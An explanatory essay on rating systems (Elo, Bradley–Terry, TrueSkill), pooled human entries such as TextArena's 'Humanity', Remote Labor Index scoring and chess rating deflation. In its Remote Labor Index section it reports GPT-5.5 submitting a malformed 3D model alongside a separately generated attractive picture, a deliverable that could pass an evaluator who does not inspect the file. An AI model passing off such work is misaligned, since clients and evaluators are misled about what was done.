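# What "superhuman" means when the human baseline is a pooled rating

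## What a rating measures and what "superhuman" can mean

An AI leaderboard ranks AI systems. On some leaderboards, the systems play one another at chess, poker or word games, and a formula turns the wins, draws and losses into one number per competitor, called a rating. The method comes from chess, where federations have long used it to compare players who may never have met. Some AI leaderboards also let people play, and may enter all of them as a single competitor. *TextArena* (2025), a set of text-based games for language models, does this with an entry called "Humanity".

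Suppose an AI system on a rating list has a rating of 1700, and the pooled human entry, which represents everyone who played, has 1500. The 200-point gap alone only predicts results between these two entries. Whether it justifies calling the system superhuman depends on how the ratings were produced and which people the speaker means by "human".

### From results to ratings

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the best-known rating method in 1959, and FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970. An Elo rating predicts scores. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the expected score of player A against player B is

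E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives this formula as a close approximation to the printed tables that the federation uses in practice. Equal ratings yield an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 100 points yields 0.64, and a lead of 200 yields 0.76. An expected score differs from a chance of winning. A player could average 0.76 by winning 76 games in a hundred and losing 24, or by winning 52 and drawing the other 48.

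After each game both ratings move according to the gap between the actual score S and the expected one:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E)

The factor K caps how far one game can shift a rating. Suppose the system is rated 1700, the human entry is rated 1500, K is 20 for both, and the person playing for the human entry wins. The system had an expected score of 0.76 and scored 0, so it loses 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points and falls to 1684.8. The human entry gains the same 15.2 points and rises to 1515.2. The system would have gained only 4.8 points from a win, and would have lost 5.2 from a draw. If it keeps winning 76 of every 100 games and losing the rest, its small gains and large losses cancel on average, and the gap between the ratings settles around 200 points.

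The choice of K is a compromise between speed and stability. FIDE (2023) sets it at 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games, at 20 for most players after that, and at 10 for those who have reached 2400. By FIDE's own older estimate, a rating mostly reflects the last 75 or so games when K = 10, and the last 30 or so when K = 25. The research group LMSYS faced the same trade-off when it launched a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. LMSYS reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that ratings from the game-by-game update varied considerably.

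Underneath the Elo formula lies an older piece of statistics. Ernst Zermelo introduced it, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formulated it again in 1952, as *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) recounts. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength w, and the probability that A beats B is

P = w_A/(w_A + w_B)

A competitor with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 in three games out of four. Writing each strength as w = 10^(R/400) and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by w_A gives the Elo formula. Because of the 400 in the exponent, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one anywhere on the scale. The model also makes the strong assumption that one number per competitor is enough to predict every pairing. It doesn't account for particular weaknesses or for opponents who know how to exploit them.

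Statisticians usually fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once, choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable, so the order of the games doesn't affect the ratings. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which language models play games against each other. The platform rates models at chess this way, using 40 games for each pair and counting a draw as half a point.

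*TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes a rating system developed at Microsoft for online gaming. The system keeps an estimate of each competitor's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A newcomer starts at 25 with an uncertainty of 25/3, or about 8.3. A result changes the estimate more when the uncertainty is high. The system also models draws explicitly, handles games with more than two sides, and treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances. On data from a test version of the video game Halo 2, it was modestly more accurate than Elo in one-against-one games, putting the two sides in the wrong order 32.4 percent of the time against Elo's 33.2 percent, but it did slightly worse than Elo in small-team games. Microsoft's gaming service displayed the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so a competitor with an estimate of 30 and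 an uncertainty of 1 showed as 27, while one with the same estimate and an uncertainty of 4 showed as 18. On a leaderboard sorted by the displayed figure, a competitor can pass another just by playing more, because more games reduce the uncertainty.

### A scale without a zero

The Elo formula depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the forecast. Ratings of 1700 and 1500 give the same forecast as 200 and 0. In Bradley–Terry terms, adding a constant to every rating multiplies every strength by the same factor, which cancels out of the fraction that gives the win probability. TrueSkill's starting value of 25 is also a convention, because shifting it and every estimate by the same amount changes no prediction.

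Whoever runs a rating list must therefore choose a reference point. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the lowest-rated model to 0, which put Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1325 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 933. If a weaker model joined and became the new zero, every other rating would rise even though no model had played better. To relate their ratings to an outside scale, the researchers also had the models play several skill levels of the chess program Stockfish and used an existing rating list for chess programs to estimate the models' ratings. They warn that these estimates become less reliable outside the range of the Stockfish levels they used.

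Because ratings have no fixed zero, they can't be compared across separate pools, a pool being a set of competitors whose results against one another determine their ratings. If the top system in an AI pool is rated 1900, the people in a human pool average 1500, and the two pools have played no games against each other, the 400-point difference is meaningless. Adding 1000 to every human rating would leave all the forecasts within each pool unchanged. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) states formally that fixing one constant is enough to determine all the strengths only if the comparisons link every competitor to every other, directly or through intermediaries. When only a few games link two groups, the estimated gap between them depends on those games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that retiring old models can break up the network of matches on a platform like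 theirs.

Even regular games between people and machines may not be enough to measure the gap in their ratings. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) requires the network of wins to be strongly connected for the Bradley–Terry fit to have a single finite solution. This means that however the competitors are divided into two groups, somebody in each group must have beaten somebody in the other. A system that wins all its games violates this condition, so the fit keeps improving as its rating rises, without limit. FIDE has the same problem with perfect scores, and its rules call the rating difference "necessarily indeterminate" and enter a notional 800. An unbeaten AI system is very probably stronger than the people it played, but the size of its published lead depends partly on how the rating system handles perfect scores.

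### Better than which people?

A rating gap, where it has a meaning, concerns particular opponents. The word "superhuman" is much looser. In its weakest sense, it means better than the average participant, whoever happened to take part. It can also mean better than the average expert or better than the best individual. In its most demanding sense, it means better than every person, including specialists who have prepared for this one opponent and people working as a team.

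Suppose the average participant is rated 1500, the average expert 1900, the best individual 2300 and an AI system 1600. The system's expected score is 0.64 against the average participant, 0.15 against the average expert and about 0.02 against the best individual. Calling this system "superhuman" would be accurate in the weakest of these senses and badly misleading in the others. The list of ratings can't establish the most demanding sense, because a specialist's rating comes from games against the usual field and is a poor guide to how the same specialist would do after three months studying the system's past games.

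*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a paper in game theory, acknowledges that the meaning of "superhuman" is not always clear, for instance in games where one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Under the paper's own definition, a general system must outperform a human player in at least one game, be outperformed in none, and never use a strategy that human experts would judge below average.

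The most influential attempt is "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scale also applies to narrow systems. All but its lowest level compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare it only with adults fluent in English.

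| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (first called Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
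| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

As defined, the top level is the most demanding sense of "superhuman", but the examples apply it less strictly. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at Level 5 because it outperforms the world's top scientists, which is a comparison with the best individuals. They put Deep Blue at Level 4, although it beat the reigning world chess champion in a match. They describe these placements as approximate and leave the design of an actual test to later work.

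Such a test could not confirm that a system had reached the last step of the ladder, because no sample of people can establish a figure of 100 percent. If a system outscores all 100 skilled adults picked at random, up to about 3 percent of all skilled adults could still be better than it, at the usual 95 percent confidence. In a skilled population of one million, that would be about 30,000 people.

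Later papers still use the ladder, though with different comparison groups. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, repeats the 100 percent threshold. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan their safety work around Level 4 and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, keep the percentiles but replace the skilled adults with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They acknowledge that a practical sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, and that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. Outside the company, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a single "well-educated adult" as its standard.

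*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar for the top level. It uses AGI for a system at roughly the human median, and reserves artificial superintelligence for one that surpasses large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough picture, it suggests tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It specifies a date because people perform better with better tools and textbooks, and because without a cut-off the experts could in principle build a superintelligence and let it do the task. Within one company, then, "human" has meant skilled adults, adults with a secondary education, and hypothetical organizations the size of a research field.

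### What an anchor would have to do

A rating scale has no zero of its own, so someone has to choose a fixed point, called an anchor. The first requirement for an anchor is that it represent the same level of play over time. A leaderboard's operator could fix the human entry at 1500 permanently and shift everyone else's rating to fit, but if next year's participants are stronger than this year's, 1500 will represent a higher level of play, and a 200-point lead over it will be harder to achieve. A frozen copy of a chess program, run on the same settings, comes much closer to meeting this requirement than any changing group of people.

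A lead over a chess program implies nothing about people until people have played that program too. An anchor for the word "superhuman" has to represent a group of people, and we need to know who they were, how they came to take part, and what time and tools they had. Whether they should have tools at all is a difficult question. Morris and colleagues leave it open and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they would prefer a comparison with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

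The anchor must also support the sense of "superhuman" being claimed. The sample that Burnell and colleagues propose would be a good basis for saying that a system outperforms the median adult with a secondary education, but a poor one for claims about the best people in a field. A long match against a world champion would provide evidence about the best individual, but it wouldn't show how the system would fare against a team of specialists who had studied its games.

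## How many people become one entry on a leaderboard

TextArena, the platform with the "Humanity" entry, opened in January 2025. Leon Guertler and Bobby Cheng of A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, founded it with Leshem Choshen of IBM Research.

### How "Humanity" gets its number

To get a *TextArena* rating for a model, a developer changes one line of code and supplies a name, a description and an email address. The model then plays online against "other submitted models and humans", according to the package page. One release offered fifteen games online, including chess, poker and a short negotiation game. The site calculates ratings from the results using TrueSkill, with its usual starting values of 25 for skill and 25/3 for uncertainty.

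*TextArena* pools all human players into one leaderboard entry, Humanity. If a strong chess player beats a model, Humanity's chess rating goes up. If a beginner then loses to the same model, the rating goes down, as if one competitor had played both games. *TextArena* calls this entry a "natural benchmark" for the models. The paper describes two kinds of online match, model against model and model against human, so Humanity's rating comes only from games against models.

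TextArena's *How We Calculate TrueSkill* describes TrueSkill as "designed to converge to your actual skill level over time". That aim makes sense for one person, but the Humanity entry pools many people and has no single skill level. Its estimate settles at a level that depends on the current mix of people and opponents, and moves when that mix changes. The uncertainty figure measures doubt about the entry's average results, so it shrinks as more games are played, even if the people behind the entry range from beginners to masters. An estimate of 27 with an uncertainty of 1 wouldn't mean that most people play at a level between 26 and 28.

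TextArena also rates competitors separately in each game, so Humanity's chess and poker ratings may come from largely different people. The platform then combines these ratings into a profile of ten "soft skills", such as bluffing, persuasion and spatial thinking. Each game has weighted labels for up to five skills, and a competitor's score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings in the relevant games. *TextArena* opens with a chart that compares leading models with Humanity on all ten skills. Each model's profile describes a single system, but Humanity's could combine the chess results of keen players with the poker results of beginners, and so may not match any real person.

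The amount of human play behind the Humanity entry is hard to establish. *TextArena* reports that 283 models had taken part and that the platform hosted 64 models anyone could play for free, but it doesn't give the number of people or human games. IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* reports a total of more than 100,000 games by 216 models. It lists the top three scores at the time (29.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 28.1 for Qwen-Max and 27.5 for Gemini 2.0) but no score for Humanity. The abstract of *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* describes a TextArena dataset of about 38,000 matches across 30 games, "including human players", but doesn't count them separately. These totals are little help in judging Humanity's chess rating, because its reliability depends on how many games of chess people played, which could be a very small part of the whole.

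Guertler told IBM Research that no AI had yet been superhuman at negotiation, and added, "We don't even know what that would look like." On a leaderboard with a Humanity entry, the obvious candidate is a model that ranks above Humanity in the negotiation game. Whether that model would be superhuman depends on which people the entry represents.

### Two groups behind one rating

Suppose the people behind a human entry fall into two groups. If they had entries of their own, everyone in the weaker group would have an Elo rating of 1200 and everyone in the stronger group 1800. Each group plays half of the pool's games, and no game ends in a draw. (Elo makes the arithmetic simpler, but pooling causes the same trouble under TrueSkill.)

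The pool's score against an AI system is the average of the two groups' scores. Running the Elo formula backwards then gives the rating at which a single player would get that score. If the AI has rating R and the pool scores s against it,

implied rating = R + 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s))

| AI's rating | Score of the 1200 group | Score of the 1800 group | Pool's score | Pool's implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
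| 1100 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1353 |
| 1500 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1500 |
| 1700 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1590 |
| 1900 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 1647 |

The people are the same in every row, yet the implied rating climbs by almost 300 points as the opponent gets stronger. This happens because a score can't go above 1 or below 0, so the Elo score curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Against the AI at 1100, the stronger players already score close to 1, so they average only 0.34 more per game than the weaker players despite being rated 600 points higher. The weaker group's losses therefore pull the pool's rating well below 1500. Against the AI at 1900, the weaker players score close to 0, so nearly all of the pool's score comes from the stronger group, and the pool performs like a player rated 1647.

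A rating that fits one opponent can therefore badly mispredict results against another. If an operator calculated the pool's rating from games against the AI at 1100 and got 1353, the Elo formula would predict a human score of 0.04 against the AI at 1900, but the same people would score 0.19. On a real leaderboard, the human entry plays many models, and its rating is a compromise among the ratings that would fit its results against each one.

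The AI at 1700 shows how the word "superhuman" can mislead. It beats the pool in 65 percent of games, and its rating is 110 points above the pool's implied 1590, but it loses 64 percent of its games against the stronger group. If the two groups are the same size, half of all participants would beat it more often than not. Its lead over the pool comes from the weaker group, which it beats 95 percent of the time.

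So far each group has played the same number of games. Now suppose that each group has 100 people, and that the weaker players play 40 games each while the stronger ones play 10. The pooled rating averages over games, so each weaker player counts four times as much as each stronger one, and the weaker group accounts for 80 percent of the games although it is still half of the people. Against the AI at 1700, the pool's score drops from 0.35 to 0.17 and its implied rating from 1590 to 1425. The AI's lead grows from 110 points to 275, although no player's skill has changed. If the stronger players play 40 games each and the weaker ones play 10, the pool's implied rating is 1716, and the AI ranks below it.

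More games make the pool's implied rating more precise, but the rating still depends on how many of the games each group plays. If the AI is rated 1700 and the groups split 100 games against it evenly, chance alone leaves the pool's rating uncertain by about 70 points in either direction, at 95 percent confidence. With 10,000 games, that falls to about 7 points. But if the weaker group plays 80 percent of those 10,000 games, the rating will be 1425, still with a small margin of error.

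Small experiments suffer from both problems. In *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, Lunt describes a pilot in which five friends and relatives shared one of the six player slots in a set of board-game tournaments, alongside language models and a program that moved at random. Every player met every other once per tournament, and Bradley–Terry scores summarized the results. The human slot therefore played 30 of the 90 games, an average of six per person. Even against evenly matched opponents, 30 games would leave a rating uncertain by more than 120 points either way. Lunt says the experiment can't prove anything definitively.

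Forfeits by the AI can also raise the human entry's rating. *TextArena* acknowledges that results depend partly on whether a model understands the rules and the format, and mentions reasoning models that reveal their own cards during play. Suppose the AI rated 1700 forfeits one game in five by making illegal moves, whoever the opponent is, and otherwise plays as before. With an even split between the groups, the pool's score rises from 0.35 to 0.48. If the AI's rating is held at 1700, that puts the pool at 1684 instead of 1590. A software patch that stopped the illegal moves would erase this gain. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* addresses the problem by modelling timeouts and repeated invalid moves separately from wins, draws and losses.

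The organizers of a later competition on the same platform took more care over their AI entrants. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on 944 agents from 76 teams, each with its own TrueSkill rating and the same starting values as on TextArena. For the final stage, the organizers froze the submissions, reset all the ratings and required at least 30 or 50 games, depending on the game. They still warn that any rating system is sensitive to the schedule of matches and to what counts as a win. In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, they found that rankings partly reflected which agents survived other agents' errors. An operator could also reset Humanity's rating and require a minimum number of games, but could not freeze the entry while new people can still join it.

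### A human entry made of finished work

A human baseline can be a fixed set of work that people have already done. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses such a set to measure how much freelance computer work AI agents can do. Researchers from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought or otherwise obtained samples of past work from professionals, mostly on the freelance platform Upwork. After filtering, they had 240 projects in areas such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project (mean 28.9), and the median cost was $200 (mean about $633).

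Each project consists of a written brief, the input files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own deliverable. Human evaluators then compare the two from the standpoint of a reasonable client and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work falls short of the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a client would accept it.
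3. It meets that standard and is also better overall.

The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which at least two of three evaluators give the second or third verdict. Evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. If the human professional's deliverable lacked something minor, they didn't penalize the AI for the same omission.

The index still pools many freelancers' work into one human entry. But every agent is compared with the same 240 human deliverables, and each counts once towards the automation rate, so no group of freelancers can raise or lower the human entry by appearing more often. The averaging now happens across projects. In the first round, the successes clustered in audio, images, report writing and interactive data charts, so an agent's overall rate was a poor guide to its chances on other work, such as an architectural drawing.

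Manus, the best agent in that first round, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects. The highest rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Some of this rise may come from better test conditions for the agents. The original tests capped spending at $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety raised the cap to $50 for its newer tests, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave the agents up to 24 hours and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second AI agent that criticized each draft until it accepted the draft or the budget ran out. The human deliverables stayed the same throughout, so only the AI side of the comparison changed.

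A fixed human entry also needs a consistent evaluator. The Center for AI Safety built an automated evaluator and calibrated it on four earlier agents so that its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3 percent. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how an evaluator could be misled. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed model and produced the attractive picture separately with an image generator, which an evaluator would notice only by opening the 3D file. If every pass counts as a win, GPT-5.5 would be about 265 Elo points below the professionals under the automated evaluator and about 470 below under the human evaluators, so the choice of evaluator alone changes the gap by about 200 points.

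### What a human Elo of 1,000 means

The first agents failed almost every project, so the automation rate barely distinguished them, and Mazeika and colleagues added an Elo score. Evaluators looked at two agents' deliverables for the same project, with the professional's work alongside for reference, and decided which was closer to something a client would accept. If both agents had completed the project, the evaluators compared overall quality. They compared each pair of agents on at least 10 projects, with a median of 25. The researchers averaged the verdicts for each pair, added the comparisons between agents and professionals from the automation-rate tests, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the combined data. They put the results on the usual Elo scale, with the human entry at exactly 1,000.

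Manus came out at 509. Its results against the professionals alone imply a much lower figure. A competitor that wins 2.5 percent of the time has odds of 0.025 to 0.975, and the formula for the implied rating gives

1,000 + 400 × log₁₀(0.025/0.975) ≈ 364

The same calculation gives the results below for the other agents. GPT-5 appears twice because the researchers tested it both with a text command line and with a graphical desktop.

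| Agent | Automation rate | Elo implied by that rate alone | Published Elo | Score against professionals implied by published Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 364 | 509 | 5.6% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 331 | 468 | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 241 | 454 | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 331 | 441 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 (command line) | 1.7% | 292 | 436 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 (desktop) | 0.8% | 170 | 431 | 3.6% |
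| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 170 | 411 | 3.3% |

Ties can't explain the discrepancy, because giving half credit for them can only lower Manus's implied Elo from 364, which would widen the gap. The automation rate includes projects on which the AI only equalled the professional, but according to the paper's appendix, the researchers counted a majority verdict of "indifferent" as half a win for each side. If all six of Manus's successes were ties, its score against the professionals would be 1.25 percent and its implied Elo about 241.

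The comparisons between agents can't account for the gap either. If Manus did far better against the other agents than its record against professionals would suggest, the fit would raise its rating, but these comparisons can't raise all seven agents at once. In a standard Bradley–Terry fit, each competitor's total predicted score across its comparisons must equal its actual total, and this includes the human entry. The published ratings predict that agents would score 4.1 percent against professionals on average, while the automation rates average 1.6 percent even with every tie counted as a full win for the AI. Since the prediction is too high for every agent, no weighting of the comparisons would make the human entry's totals match.

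Something else must have narrowed the gap between the professionals and the agents. It may have been regularization, a common statistical technique that pulls estimates towards one another to avoid extreme values when data are limited, but this is a guess because the appendix doesn't mention it. Whatever the cause, the published Elo scores are more useful for ranking the agents than for judging their distance from the professionals. The published scores put Manus 491 points behind the professionals, while the direct comparisons put it at least 636 behind.

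Ties matter much more near the top of the scale. Mazeika and colleagues designed the Elo score so that an AI could eventually pass 1,000, but they describe its link to human performance in two conflicting ways. The main text equates the automation rate with the probability of "a win or tie against the human baseline" and uses this to place the human entry on the scale. On that reading, an AI reaches 1,000 when its automation rate reaches 50 percent. It could do so without ever producing better work than the professional, by matching them on half of the projects and failing the other half. Under the appendix's rule of half credit for ties, the same AI would score 25 percent and be rated about 809.

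How ties are scored affects how close Fable 5 appears to be to the human baseline. The leaderboard for Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranks agents by automation rate, which combines ties and wins in one percentage. Fable 5's rate of 15.8 percent corresponds to an Elo of about 709 if ties count as wins for the AI, or about 573 if ties earn half credit and all of its successes were ties.

Half credit for ties is the better rule if 1,000 is supposed to mean parity with the professionals. Suppose a second set of freelancers, exactly as good as the first, completes the same briefs. Evaluators prefer the new work on 20 percent of projects, prefer the original on 20 percent and call the remaining 60 percent ties. With half credit for ties, the second set scores 50 percent and is rated 1,000. If every tie counts in its favour, it scores 80 percent and is rated 1,241. An AI that had just passed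 1,000 under that rule would still be about 240 points behind these freelancers.

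## How a rating scale moves when no player has changed: the case of chess

A pooled human entry's rating can change because different people play or because they meet different opponents. Ratings can also drift when everyone plays as well as before, because each rating depends partly on the points that other players brought into the pool. This drift is called inflation when the same level of skill earns a higher rating than it used to, and deflation when it earns a lower one. Chess players have argued about both for decades, and in 2024 FIDE considered deflation serious enough to change most of the ratings on its list.

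### Points that change hands

When two players have the same K factor, one gains exactly as many rating points from a game as the other loses. Suppose ten equally strong players are all rated 1500, for a total of 15,000 points. However many games they play against each other, the total stays at 15,000 and each rating fluctuates around 1500.

An eleventh player then joins. She is as strong as the others but enters the list at 1200, perhaps after a bad first tournament. The Elo formula expects her to score 0.15 per game against them, and she scores 0.50. With K at 20, she gains about 7 points in an average early game and her opponent loses 7. This continues until her rating matches theirs. The eleven players now share 16,200 points, so they all settle near 1473. The original ten have each lost about 27 points without playing any worse.

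Suppose an AI system had played in this pool before she arrived, and its operator retired it at 1490, 10 points below everyone else. Its frozen rating is now 17 points above all eleven people, so anyone reading the list would conclude that it was the strongest player. If the operator switched it back on, it would still score slightly less than half the points against each of them.

Departures also affect the scale. Suppose the newcomer really was a 1200 player when she joined and improved over several years until she equalled the others. The ratings would again settle near 1473. If she then retired, she would take about 1473 points out of a pool to which she had brought 1200, and the ten remaining players would stay near 1473. A player who joins at 1500, declines and retires at 1300 instead leaves 200 points to the others.

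FIDE's K factors differ between players, so one player's gain doesn't always equal the other's loss. Newcomers have a K of 40, and so do juniors, who keep it until the end of the year in which they turn 18 as long as their rating stays below 2300. If the newcomer in the example has a K of 40 and the others 20, she gains two points for every one they lose, and everyone settles near 1486. That roughly halves the deflation, though the retired AI still has the highest rating. The higher K doesn't reduce deflation when two juniors play each other, because their combined rating stays the same even if both have improved since their last tournament.

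### More players above 2700

Most chess fans who worry about rating drift have inflation among the best players in mind. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) reports that only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov reached 2700 in the early 1970s. On some lists from that decade, nobody did. In July 2026, 35 players were rated above 2700. Garry Kasparov became the first player to pass 2800 in January 1990, and fifteen players have now done so. The average ratings of the top ten and top fifty players began to climb in the late 1980s and later levelled off.

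Over the same period the list grew about a thousandfold, from 555 players on the first list to around 560,000 in July 2026. At first a man needed a rating of at least 2205 to appear on it. According to Voigt (2021), *The Elo ratings*, this minimum fell in 1993 to 2005, in 2001 to 1800, in 2004 to 1600 and in 2006 to 1400. It later fell to 1000.

One explanation for the growth in the number of players above 2700 is that this influx pushed up ratings at the top. This would require enough newcomers to have entered with ratings too high for their skill and lost the surplus points to established players, with some of those points eventually reaching the top players. Another explanation is that the best players are better than before. They can train with databases and strong chess programs, and a larger pool gives more people with exceptional talent the chance to develop it. A count of players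 above 2700 can't distinguish these explanations, because it would rise under either. Studies that grade the players' moves have found little or no inflation.

Howard also reports that the average rating of everyone at 2205 or above has stayed roughly constant since the early 1980s. This is weak evidence that the scale is stable, because an average taken above a fixed cut-off can stay almost constant even when every rating shifts. If every rating rose by 50 points overnight, many players from just below 2205 would join the group near its lower edge and pull the average back down.

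### Favourites who score too little

The case for deflation is stronger among lower-rated players because it rests on game results. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE's Qualification Commission on and off for about fifteen years, compared the scores that FIDE's tables predict with the results of five years of rated games. Players with a 200-point lead should score 76 percent, but they scored 68 percent, which the Elo formula would predict for a lead of about 131 points. At that rate, a player with a K of 20 would lose about 16 rating points over ten such games.

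The shortfall already existed fifteen years earlier and had grown since. Near the bottom of the list, players rated about 1000 scored 19 percent against players rated near 1400, where the tables predict 8 percent. Even masters began to score less against much weaker opponents. Against players rated at least 412 points lower, those rated between 2400 and 2799 scored more than 95 percent in 2010 and 2011, 94.2 percent in 2016 and 2017, and 92.1 percent in 2022 and 2023.

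Sonas eventually described the problem as ratings that had become "too spread out". The table below compares the published ratings of four groups with the ratings implied by their scores against opponents rated near 1400.

| Published rating | Rating implied by results against 1400-rated opponents |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1144 |
| 1100 | 1197 |
| 2000 | 1731 |
| 2200 | 1865 |

The lowest and highest groups are 1200 points apart on the list, but their results correspond to a gap of only about 720. Sonas found that between 1000 and 2000, where most players are rated, the real gaps between players were about 60 percent of the published ones. Eight or ten different ways of measuring them gave roughly the same figure. No single group can be called overrated or underrated. Players rated between 1500 and 1700, for example, did worse than predicted against weaker opponents and better than predicted against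 stronger ones.

Age could also explain why favourites score less than their ratings predict. Juniors tend to be better than their ratings because they are improving, and older players worse because they are declining, so a higher-rated veteran may score less than expected against a rising junior even if the scale is sound. Comments from the grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja led Sonas to rework some of the calculations to account for this. The earlier, longer report, also called *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2023), identifies the ages from 20 to 38 as stable. From 2015 to 2021, players of those ages scored an average of 55.2 percent, matching their expected score. Games within this group can therefore test whether ratings are too spread out, with little effect from age. Sonas maintains that ratings are too far apart for players of all ages, and estimates the total deflation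 at about 110 million points.

Uncertainty in the ratings can also make favourites score less than predicted. Suppose that among players with a published lead of 200 points, half really lead by 400 and the other half are level with their opponents. The published lead is right on average, but the first half will score 91 percent and the second half 50 percent, which averages about 70 percent instead of 76. Sonas expected the proposed correction to remove about two-thirds of the shortfall, and attributed the rest mainly to ratings above 2000, which the correction would not change. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), a blog post about the proposal, finds that uncertainty alone could produce the remaining shortfall. If that is right, up to a third of the original shortfall may be due to uncertainty rather than drift.

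### A shift and a stretch

Equal rating differences on the Elo scale should give equal chances. In the example from *Will it become fair enough?* (Krunic, 2024), a 1658 player should have the same chances against a 1398 player as a 2658 player has against a 2398 player. The newcomer who entered at 1200 shifted the ratings without changing this. Once they had settled, the ten original players had all dropped by the same 27 points, and the differences between them still predicted their results.

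A shift in the rating scale distorts comparisons across time, such as comparing today's players with a retired AI or using a fixed number such as 2000 to mean "expert" for ten years. An AI that stays in the pool and plays regularly can still be compared with current players, because its rating moves along with theirs.

Sonas found a stretch, in which the gaps between ratings grow. A stretch can distort an AI's rating even if all its games took place last week. Suppose an AI scores 76 percent against people rated 1500, on a list where real gaps are 60 percent of published ones. The formula gives it a rating of 1700, and by that rating it should lose to people rated 1800. But those people are actually only 180 points better than the 1500 group, and the AI is 200 points better, so it would score slightly more than half against them.

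If the same AI plays only people rated 2000, the error goes the other way. These players are really 300 points better than the 1500 group, which puts them 100 points above the AI. The AI scores 36 percent against them and gets a rating of 1900. It then appears to be 50 points better than people rated 1850, although they would narrowly beat it. The AI's rating therefore varies by 200 points with the choice of human opponents, and a claim that it has passed a given group can be wrong in either direction.

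### Why the lower part of the list sank

In the eleven-player example, everyone plays everyone else, so the loss spreads evenly. FIDE's pool is far less well mixed. Underrated newcomers mostly play others near the bottom of the list and take points from them first. Those opponents then become slightly underrated themselves and take points from the next people they play. The best grandmasters mainly play each other, so the loss reaches them last. Ratings at the bottom fall while those at the top barely change, and the gap between them widens. Sonas calls the effect deflation but thinks "downward expansion" may be more accurate.

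By early 2024 Sonas thought that rating deflation had reached players above 2600, whose number had fallen for several months in a row. The number of players rated 2200 or above had stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January since 2010 and had shrunk in each of the last five years, while the whole list grew rapidly. These counts are weaker evidence than the scores, because using them requires judging how many of the new players should have become masters by now.

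Sonas mainly blames the formula for first ratings. A newcomer's first rating could come from as few as five games, so luck played a large part in it. A terrible first tournament made the rating too low, and a wonderful one made it too high. From 2010 to 2013, players whose first rating was between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games, while those who started above 2000 lost points. The two groups roughly cancelled out. At that time, 46 percent of first ratings were between 1600 and 1899.

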